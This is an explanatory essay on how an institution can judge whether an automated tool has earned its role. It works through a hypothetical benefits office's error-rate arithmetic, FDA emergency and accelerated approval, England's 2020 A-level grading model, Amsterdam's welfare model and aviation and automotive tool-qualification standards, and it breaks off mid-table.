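# How an institution can decide whether an automated tool has earned its role

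## What does it mean for a tool to earn a role?

Many institutions now use automated tools for part of their work, such as picking out suspect benefits claims, reading hospital scans or sorting the documents in a lawsuit. The tool may be a simple scoring formula or a large AI model. Its role is a particular task on a particular kind of material, with people acting on the results. A tool has earned its role when the institution has good evidence that it does the task well enough to keep using it. The subject draws on the theory of public accountability, philosophical work about trust and the statistics of diagnostic tests.

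Institutions often adopt a tool because nothing else can handle the volume of work. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough staff to check 10,000 by hand. If it wants every claim checked, it needs a tool. That need reasonably explains why the office uses the tool, but only evidence of how many faulty claims the tool finds and how many honest claimants it inconveniences can show that the office should keep it.

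### Roles that carry an obligation to answer

Unlike a streaming service that recommends a dull film, a benefits office that stops a payment may have to defend the decision before a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word "accountability" had come to cover transparency, efficiency, integrity and much else, and Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether an official or agency met it.

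An office that publishes its tool's error rates is transparent, which helps, but under Bovens's definition it is not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the figures. The consequences his definition requires can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot impose sanctions but still win redress for people, and audit offices usually expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition and require only reporting and debate. Bovens kept them because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. His version seems right for automated tools, because an institution that risks nothing has little reason to look for its tool's mistakes.

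An accountability-heavy role is a task whose results an institution must explain and justify to someone who can question and sanction it. The explanation comes after the fact. A court may ask in November about a payment that the office stopped in March, and the office can show how well the tool was working only if it kept records at the time. The tool cannot be held accountable in the office's place, because it has no obligations and nothing to lose. The office therefore has to account for both its decision on the claim and its earlier decision to let the tool influence such decisions.

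### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance on a tool, trust in it and its trustworthiness are different things, but people talk about them as if they were the same. Arguments for keeping a tool often shift from one to another.

To rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this account from the philosopher Richard Holton and notes that a person can rely on something while doubting it. A claims officer who thinks poorly of the software still relies on it if she works through its list every morning. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier holds that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. Trust is an attitude, but trustworthiness is a property, so whether a tool is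 trustworthy doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it.

Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in Baier's sense. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argued that nobody can, because AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so what people call trust in it is a form of reliance. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues reached a similar position from medical ethics in *Before and beyond trust* (2021). They objected that asking patients to trust medical AI means asking them to make themselves vulnerable to companies that have given them little reason to. They preferred reliance based on proven capacity, predictable behaviour and enforceable responsibility. The philosophers Simion and Kelp, whose view is discussed in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), are more permissive. They consider an AI system trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to fulfil the obligations that come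 with its function, whether or not it has goodwill. A benefits office doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on any of these views it still has to find out whether the tool can do the job.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers the most practical test. The paper speaks of trusting AI because people tend to treat AI as if it had intentions. It defines a model as trustworthy relative to a "contract" if the model can keep up some stated behaviour, and it calls trust warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because its interface looks polished. Polish does go along with quality, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if somebody secretly made the model's predictions worse, this user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model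 is excellent. Researchers could test this by measuring people's trust in a tool, making the tool better or worse, and measuring again. The further the trust moves, the more of it was warranted.

Other people's confidence in a tool does not show that it has earned a role. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well, and that surveys of who trusts whom cannot show where to place it. O'Neill rejected the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Placing trust well requires evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand. With software, honesty and motivation are questions about the vendor, while the office can test the tool itself for competence and reliability. Use of the same software by a hundred other offices is no better evidence than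 the biscuit sales, unless some of those offices have tested it. O'Neill also argued that systems of accountability "do not earn their keep" if the evidence they provide is poor or unintelligible.

Attitudes also predict behaviour only loosely. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment with dermatologists in which trust in the system explained only 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on its advice. Trust had a clearer effect on the quality of their reliance. More trusting doctors were more likely to take the system's advice when it was right, but less likely to keep to their own correct judgement when it was wrong. A campaign to make staff trust a tool would presumably have both effects. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) recounts how research on automation has aimed at appropriate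 reliance rather than more trust, partly for this reason.

### Good enough for which use?

Gathering evidence that a tool performs well enough is called validation. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from an international quality standard, in which validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A tool can therefore be valid only for particular uses.

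People already trust one another with some tasks and not others. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, gave the example of trusting a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. The same distinction applies to software, even within a single task. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a program for classifying medical samples can do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features.

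At the benefits office, evidence that a tool is good at choosing which claims staff should look at is not evidence that it can refuse claims unaided. Even if the software and its error rates are identical in both uses, a false alarm takes some of an officer's time when the tool selects claims for review, but deprives a household of its income when the tool refuses them.

Developers' test scores raise the same difficulty. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) compares a developer's score on questions about supplied texts with a firm's own study of memos that its staff had reviewed. Both results can be sound but measure different things. The firm's study might support using the tool for one type of request, provided that a person always reviews the output, but not for another. It might also not show how the tool will perform once it retrieves its material in a new way. *Validity,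 Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions record such reasoning in a "Validity Case", which gives the evidence for each important claim, including claims that an interface only implies. The paper rejects any universal accuracy threshold. It also warns against averaging everything into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

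Few offices can follow a tool's internal reasoning, so most must judge it by its record. Jacovi and colleagues call the resulting confidence extrinsic trust, which they say is in essence trust in the evaluation. The test cases must have the right answers and resemble the cases the tool will handle, and conditions must not change much between testing and use. The score must also measure what the institution cares about. O'Neill complains that officials in public services choose performance indicators because they are easy to count, and exam passes then stand in for good teaching.

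### The benefits office in figures

Suppose that 2,000 of the office's 100,000 claims contain a serious error. The tool flags some claims for a check by staff and passes the rest. Over a year the results are these:

| | Tool flags the claim | Tool passes the claim | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claim has a serious error | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Claim is sound | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 93,400 | 100,000 |

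The usual measures of a tool's accuracy are all ratios of numbers in this table, and people get confused when they lose track of which number they are dividing by.

The catch rate is the share of real problems that the tool finds, here 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound cases that the tool wrongly flags, here 4,900 out of 98,000, or 5%. Medical papers tend to give the specificity instead, which is the share of sound cases that the tool doesn't flag, here 95%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) defines sensitivity and specificity, as well as the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right. For the office, that is 1,700 out of 6,600, or about 26%.

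So a tool with an 85% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate is wrong about roughly three of every four claims that it flags. Nothing has gone amiss in the arithmetic. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 85% of a small one. With *p* for the share of claims that are faulty, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

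$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.85}{0.02 \times 0.85 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.26$$

The result depends heavily on *p*. If the tool's two rates stay the same but only 500 of the year's claims are faulty, the tool flags 425 of them along with 4,975 sound ones, and just 8% of flags are correct. If 10,000 claims are faulty, 65% of flags are correct, but the tool flags 13,000 claims, more than the staff can check. If a vendor truthfully reports that two in three flags were correct at another office, this office may therefore still learn very little about how the tool would perform here.

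*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) cites repeated findings that most physicians cannot work out how likely a disease is after a positive test. Its example is a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false positive for 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% of women have the disease. A woman who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Counts make this easier to see, as the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. An office that must explain itself to a lay forum would do well to present a table of counts and put the percentages in an appendix.

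Overall accuracy, the figure people most often quote, is the least useful here. The tool gets 94,800 of the 100,000 claims right, or 94.8%, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 98% right.

The office also never sees the whole table in its daily work. Staff check the 6,600 flagged claims and learn that 1,700 of them are faulty. They don't see the 300 faulty claims that the tool passed along with 93,100 sound ones, so the catch rate stays unknown until somebody checks a sample of the passed claims. The office has the capacity to do this, with 3,400 manual checks a year left over. Whether a catch rate of 85% would then count as good depends on what the office compares it with.

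### What a tool's being in use can show

If the tool were ten times worse and caught 170 faulty claims instead of 1,700, the staff still could not check 100,000 claims by hand, and "we had no other way" would be just as true. Like confidence based on a polished interface, confidence based on the lack of an alternative would remain however bad the tool became. By the test of Jacovi and colleagues, that confidence is unwarranted, however good the tool is.

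In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill observed that people who say they mistrust the water company mostly go on drinking tap water. This suggests some trust, since those with serious doubts can boil it or buy bottled water. Where people have no choice, she argued, their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Ten years of running the same software at the benefits office would therefore not show that the staff trusted it, because the office had too many claims to handle without it. Complaints from its claims officers would not prove the software bad, either.

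Necessity may still justify something, perhaps a period of use while the office collects the missing evidence. If an auditor asks why the office uses a tool at all, the staffing figures are a full answer, but to explain why it uses this particular tool, the office needs the table filled in with real numbers.

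## What can having no alternative justify?

The argument from necessity is that someone has to check the claims and the staff cannot check 100,000 of them by hand, so the software has to do it.

Both premises may be true, but the conclusion needs a third, that the software can check claims. A ladder that is too short won't reach the window, even if it is the only one in the house. The two premises show only that either the software does the job or the job goes undone, and nobody can tell which without testing the software. Necessity here means that an institution uses a tool because it has no other way to do the task at the required volume or speed. This is a fact about the institution's resources, so it can't establish the third premise, which is about the tool.

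### Using a tool and vouching for its output

A weak tool can still be worth using when staff are scarce. If the benefits office checked 10,000 claims picked at random, it would expect to find about 200 of the 2,000 faulty ones. With the tool choosing, staff check 6,600 claims and find 1,700 faulty ones, when the same number picked at random would include about 132. So for choosing which claims staff look at, the tool only has to beat the 2% of faulty claims that random selection would find (leaving aside, for now, whose claims it picks). The office will know within weeks whether it does, because officers check every claim the tool flags.

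Even when having no alternative justifies using the program, it does not justify misdescribing the result. Suppose the office tells parliament that it "reviewed" all 100,000 claims. Staff looked at only 6,600, and a program scored the other 93,400, of which 300 contain serious errors. Similarly, a doctor in a remote clinic with no X-ray machine may be right to treat a wrist by feel, but she must not write "X-ray: no fracture" in the notes.

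Someone who reads that a claim was reviewed, or that accounts were audited, will infer that a serious error would probably have been found. The office needs evidence that the catch rate is high enough to support that inference. An unearned label can also do harm. An outside auditor who believes the office has reviewed every claim may sample fewer of them, and the public then loses a check it had before the tool arrived.

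### The options that the argument hides

"The task" in the first premise usually means handling every case by the existing deadline and to the old standard. Somebody chose each of those conditions and could change it.

The office could do less, by checking one claim in ten or only those above a certain sum. It could take longer, which works well for a single backlog and badly for a steady stream: with 100,000 new claims a year and 10,000 checks, the queue grows by 90,000 annually. It could give the tool a narrower role, choosing claims for staff and deciding nothing. Or it could pay the claims and say openly that it has not fully checked most of them. These options combine, and their costs differ:

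| What the office does | Claims staff check | Faulty claims they find | What it can truthfully report |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Checks a random tenth | 10,000 | about 200 | Staff checked one claim in ten |
| Lets the tool choose | 6,600 | 1,700 | Software screened every claim; staff checked 6,600 |
| Lets a useless tool choose | 6,600 | about 132 | Software screened every claim; staff checked 6,600 |

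The last two rows support exactly the same sentence, so an honest report also needs an estimate of what the software misses.

The office may well decide to use the tool after seeing this table. But it could no longer justify that decision by saying it had no alternative. It would have to say that it preferred the tool to checking one claim in ten, and a parliamentary committee can examine and dispute that judgement.

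### How American law keeps need apart from proof

Drug regulators face the most urgent form of the argument from necessity, because people may die while regulators wait for evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a product for emergency use before it has met the ordinary standard. This power comes from section 360bbb-3 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*.

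The Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) describes how emergency authorisation works. Cabinet secretaries determine that an emergency exists and declare that it warrants emergency authorisations. For each product, the FDA must then conclude that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no approved alternative is adequate and available. Ordinary approval requires much stronger evidence of safety and efficacy.

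The absence of an alternative is only one of the conditions. It allows a lower standard of proof, but the product still has to meet that standard. If no treatment for a disease exists and a new drug shows no sign of working, the FDA has no power to authorise it. By law, cabinet secretaries judge how bad the emergency is and the FDA judges the product, so the severity of the emergency cannot by itself count as evidence for the drug.

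Other parts of the statute limit the permission. It lasts only while the declaration is in force, and under the U.S. Code (2016) each authorisation must state the diseases or conditions for which people may use the product. Authorisation also doesn't make the product an approved one. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page describes the power as covering "unapproved medical products or unapproved uses of approved medical products". A benefits office that followed this model would use its software but still describe the claims as unreviewed.

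### The antibody tests of 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in guidance of 16 March 2020, the FDA allowed developers to sell antibody tests without individual authorisation. These tests look for signs of past infection in the blood, and officials wanted them quickly so that researchers could assess how widespread the virus was, according to CNN. A developer had only to validate its test and notify the FDA, as RAPS's *CDER officials dissect early pandemic test guidance* explains. Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the agency they planned to sell tests, and by the end of April 164 had done so, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*.

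Many of the tests performed poorly. MedTech Dive notes that government officials were meanwhile promoting them as a way to help reopen the economy. When few people have had the disease, even a fairly good test is often wrong about the people it marks as previously infected, just as the benefits office's tool is often wrong about the claims it flags. Some of the people wrongly marked as previously infected may then stop taking precautions.

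In May the FDA revised the policy and introduced performance thresholds. Two of its officials presented each step as balancing risks and benefits while public health needs changed (Shah and Shuren, 2020, *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*). Removing inadequate tests took much longer than letting them onto the market. According to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with COVID-19 antibody tests*, the agency later dropped 225 tests that fell short of its standards, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list.

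Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, later called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had meant to revisit it after authorising several tests. Their main conclusion was that the agency should authorise products before they reach the market, and they proposed a way to evaluate them faster in the next emergency. That seems right, because a regulator in a hurry can accept weaker evidence and still insist on seeing it. Antibody tests were needed, but the March policy let the developers' own validation replace the FDA's judgement that a test may be effective.

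### Permission that outlives its deadline

The FDA also has a slower kind of provisional permission, called accelerated approval, which Congress and the agency developed in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It lets a drug for a serious condition reach patients based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug has that benefit.

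Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) make the case for accelerated approval in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half of them converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. The paper cites an estimate that cancer drugs approved this way had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. Waiting for full proof would have harmed many of those patients.

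But the confirmatory trials often run late. A study reported by RAPS followed 177 of them for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 and found that 54% had missed their due date. In 2022 a federal inspector general found that trials for 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete trials had fallen behind their original schedule.

A company whose drug is already on sale earns money from it whether or not the confirmatory trial finishes, so it has little reason to hurry if it suspects the result will be bad. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting the comparison treatment when their doctor can prescribe the drug. For these reasons, FDA guidance on cancer drugs recommends having the confirmatory trial under way when the drug is approved.

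In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that confirmatory studies be under way when it grants approval, and to withdraw drugs faster, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe. Companies now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Under later guidance, a trial counts as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, shows progress and has a realistic completion date. Under the same guidance, the drug's label must describe the uncertainty about its benefits.

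In the latest count, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026), 24 confirmatory requirements were past their original due date in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by 59 months. The number of patients eligible for an affected drug ranged from about 334, for a rare sarcoma, to more than 33,000, for a type of lung cancer. These figures look better than the earlier ones, but the three counts measure different things (drugs, trials and requirements), so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to the reforms.

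A drug whose trial is almost five years overdue effectively has an ordinary approval with less evidence behind it. This can happen without anyone deciding it, because the drug stays on sale unless someone acts to remove it. The same will be true of a tool that an office adopts "for now".

### England's calculated grades

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including A levels, the exams that largely decide university places in England. It still wanted students to receive grades, with an overall spread similar to that of other years. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

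The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calculated that using them directly would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Schools also differed in how generous they were. Ofqual therefore chose a statistical model, which worked as follows:

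1. It took the grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted that distribution if the new students' earlier exam results were stronger or weaker than their predecessors'.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past students got an A* and 19.1% got an A or better. If this year's class had 30 students with similar earlier results, about two would get an A* and four an A. The student ranked seventh would get a B, even if she would have earned an A in the exam. For very small groups, where past results are a poor guide, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

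No exam results existed for 2020, so Ofqual tested 11 candidate approaches on 2019, using only earlier years' data, and compared the predicted grades with the real ones. The chosen approach did well compared with the others. The proportion of grades it predicted exactly ranged from 26.7% in Italian to 67.9% in history. In mathematics, the largest subject, it was 60.6%, so about 33,000 of 83,898 students would have received a grade other than the one they earned.

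The report's summary gave more prominence to a more lenient measure: in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. With every school included, Ofqual's data put 41 of the 55 subjects above 90%. There was some reason to exclude small groups, since the live system would treat them differently. But "within one grade" is a generous definition of accurate, because a grade too low can lose a student a university place.

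The test was also easier than the real task. Ofqual ranked the 2019 students by their exam marks, but in 2020 it would have only the teachers' rankings. It considered its accuracy figures broadly comparable with the consistency of ordinary marking, but acknowledged that they assumed the teachers' rankings were correct. The tests could also show which of the 11 approaches was best, but not whether it was good enough to decide a person's grade.

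The certificates showed none of this uncertainty. In July, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) assured schools that universities and employers could be confident the results carried "the same currency" as those of other years. Ofqual had good reason to calculate grades when there were no exams, but much less reason to promise that a calculated B meant the same as a B earned in earlier years.

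Within days of students receiving their A-level results in August, the authorities withdrew the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student kept the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Teachers' grades had therefore been an alternative all along. Ofqual had rejected them as too generous, which was a fair objection but did not make them impossible to use. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that grades based on the teachers' assessments were on average about half a grade higher than in previous years, but that they had not introduced any substantial bias. The country had a choice between inflated grades and grades that were wrong for many individuals in ways they could not predict or influence. Describing the model as a necessity hid that choice from the public until the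 results were out.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam already had an alternative to an automated tool. Its caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. It computed a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

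Amsterdam let journalists examine its welfare fraud model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the methods and figures. The city wanted the model to reduce the number of welfare investigations, increase the share that found real problems, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the city's caseworkers.

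The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to flag applicants wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. The team changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases in its training data, and most of that gap disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Based on such results, the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model could judge which applications deserved investigation better than a staff member could.

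A live pilot followed in the summer of 2023, on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. It was again biased, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

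Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, disagreed with the decision and wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. He had a point about one fault, which was that the model flagged too many people. This was bound to happen, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports considers that a higher threshold would have fixed this easily. The shifting bias was harder to explain. De Koning conceded that the city could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating, and the city treated that doubt as a reason to stop. Others pointed out that the city had returned to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals too.

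People who received benefits had objected much earlier. An advisory council that included them called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Their objection still has force, because in the live pilot real applicants bore the cost of the model's mistakes. The pilot also had a flaw in its design. According to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening while it ran, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center's account has a human reviewing each application alongside the model.)

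Still, Amsterdam found the problems after 1,600 applications and an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, while England found them after issuing A-level grades to the whole country. The comparison is a little unfair to Ofqual, which had five months and a ministerial instruction, whereas Amsterdam had years and no emergency. But Amsterdam had also said beforehand what the model was supposed to achieve, and had kept the option of going back to its previous process.

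### The terms of a provisional authorisation

An institution in real need can borrow from these cases by granting a provisional authorisation, which is permission to use a tool for a limited time and purpose while the institution gathers the missing evidence. At the benefits office, the authorisation might look like this:

A written document limits the tool to choosing claims for staff to check. The tool may not refuse, reduce or delay a payment. The document also sets out what the office will say in public, which is that software has screened the claims and staff have checked those it flagged. If a manager later wants the tool to reject claims by itself, that requires a new application with its own evidence, just as using an emergency drug for a new disease would.

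Permission to use the tool ends after 12 months unless someone renews it. Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale while its trial runs late, and the delay hurts patients more than the company. Here, the burden of a delay should fall on the people who want to keep the tool. If the evidence isn't in by the end date, the institution switches the tool off. If its supporters need more time, they can go back to testing it without consequences for claimants, as Amsterdam did before its pilot.

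The evidence plan has to be running on the first day, for the same reason that the FDA wants trials under way at approval. The office can spend its 3,400 spare checks on a random sample of the claims that the tool passed. That sample should contain about 11 faulty claims if the tool is as good as the earlier figures suggest, and about 68 if it is no better than random selection. The office should also record false alarms by sex, nationality and whether the claimant is a parent, and keep sending some claims through the old process for comparison.

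The stopping rule states in advance which results will end the trial early. Suppose the tool still leads staff to 1,700 faulty claims, but the sample of passed claims contains 30 faulty ones. The office can then estimate that the tool missed about 820 faulty claims and that its catch rate is closer to 67% than 85%. If the office set 30 as its limit before the trial began, nobody can decide afterwards that 67% is good enough. The rule also needs a limit on unequal false alarms, since a tool can find many errors while its false alarms fall mostly on one group. Claimants who are wrongly flagged during the trial need a quick way to get the mistake corrected.

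Finally, the office needs a fallback, another way of doing the task if it withdraws the tool. Here the fallback is the random check of 10,000 claims, which would find about 200 faulty ones, roughly 1,500 fewer each year than the tool would find if it worked as hoped. The office has to keep enough trained staff to do this check, and it should state the expected loss in the authorisation. If its managers find that loss unacceptable, they should hire more checkers or prepare a second tool during the 12 months, because otherwise nobody will be willing to apply the stopping rule.

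## How much proof does a role demand, and does human checking reduce it?

The provisional authorisation limited the benefits office's tool to choosing claims for staff to check, and required separate evidence before it did anything more. Engineers who build aircraft and cars have had written rules for years on how much proof a tool needs. They grade a tool by how much harm its errors could do and how likely someone is to catch them in time, and they require less proof when someone is likely to catch them. This is justified only to the extent that people do catch the errors, and experiments show that their performance varies enormously.

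### Tools that help to build aircraft and cars

Aircraft software usually follows DO-178C, an industry standard that sets out the steps for designing, reviewing and testing it. The European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, refers developers to section 12.2 of the standard for the rules on tools. A tool that eliminates, reduces or automates one of the required steps needs formal approval, called qualification, unless engineers check all of its output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's purpose for qualification, which is to ensure that the tool "provides confidence at least equivalent to that of the ..." it replaces.

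A companion document, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves at each of five levels. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and on what the tool could do to it. A program that writes flight code can introduce an error, whereas one that only tests the code can at worst miss one, so a testing program usually needs only level 5, the least demanding. The requirements for a testing tool are stricter if engineers also use its results to justify skipping some other check. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the example of a team that tests a model of the software and then does less checking of the code generated from it. Qualifying a tool at level 1 is nearly as rigorous as testing the most critical flight software.

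The rule also covers programs that help to build or check a tool. According to a paper from FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, at levels 1 to 4 such a program needs qualification too if nobody verifies its output. A benefits office would face the same issue if it used a second AI model to mark the first one's answers.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, deals with tools in its part 8 and uses two ratings. Tool impact (TI) records whether a fault in the tool could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. It is TI1 if the developers can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) records how confident they are that something in their process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* gives the grades as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for all other cases. Together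 the two ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: high confidence of catching errors | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools need qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* rates the company's own testing tool, Reactis, at TCL3 for most uses, because most of those uses have at least one possible error that falls under TD3.

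TD3, the most demanding category, applies when a team has found that the tool's errors are unlikely to be caught. It also applies when the team has never looked into this, because it then cannot claim even medium confidence that someone will catch them.

One of the four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262 is "increased confidence from use", which requires more than the argument from long service that failed at the benefits office. itemis' *Tool qualification* says that the record of use must be documented, and that how strongly the standard recommends each method depends on how dangerous a failure of the car function would be. *Tools, Integration, and ISO 26262 Ecosystem*, a set of anonymous engineering notes, adds that the version in use must have no known, unresolved bugs that affect safety. Part of a tool's record may therefore no longer count after an upgrade.

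A history of use is also useful evidence only if failures would have been noticed. When a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a chip can run) makes a mistake, the program it produces may well crash in testing, and someone files a report. When the benefits tool passes a faulty claim, the office pays it and nothing reveals the mistake. The office would therefore see ten years without a complaint about missed claims whether the tool was good or bad.

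### The FDA's scheme for AI in drug decisions

In January 2025 the FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposed a similar scheme for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It was still a draft in September 2026, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility* (Vaibhavi M., 2026), and even a final version would only be advice.

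Under the draft, a company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the model's risk by combining model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be. The company rates decision consequence without regard to how it uses the model. Riskier models must meet stricter acceptance criteria, which are performance levels the company sets before testing.

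The draft gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks the volume in every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

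The reduction in required proof for Drug B is too large for some kinds of error. If the AI passes a batch of 10,000 vials that includes 20 underfilled ones, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials at random, the chance of finding even one of the 20 is about 10%. If the filling machine had underfilled the entire batch, the same sample would reveal it. The sample is therefore much better at catching the AI's failure to detect a batch-wide fault than its failure to detect a few bad vials, but a single rating of "low influence" covers both.

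### One document-checking tool in three roles

The benefits office might buy a program that reads the payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements attached to a claim and compares them with the claim form. How much proof the office needs depends on what it does with the results.

If the program only makes suggestions, an officer reads each file as before, with the program's list of discrepancies beside it, so she can catch both invented discrepancies and missed ones. The office would mostly want to know that the list doesn't waste her time.

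If the program sorts the files, officers open only those in which it found a discrepancy, and the rest go straight to payment. An officer who opens a file will notice if the program reported a discrepancy that isn't there, but nobody will notice one it missed in an unopened file. The office can therefore accept weaker evidence about false alarms, but it needs solid evidence about the share of real discrepancies the program catches.

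If the program decides, it pays or refuses claims by itself. A claimant it wrongly refuses can appeal only if she knows how, and only after she has lost the money, while one it overpays has little reason to appeal.

Applied by analogy, the car standard and the FDA's draft would rate the three roles like this:

| Role | Who could catch a false alarm | Who could catch a missed error | Car standard, for missed errors | FDA's draft |
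|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | The officer | The officer | TCL1, if she is reliable | Medium risk |
| Sorts | The officer | Nobody | TCL3 | High risk |
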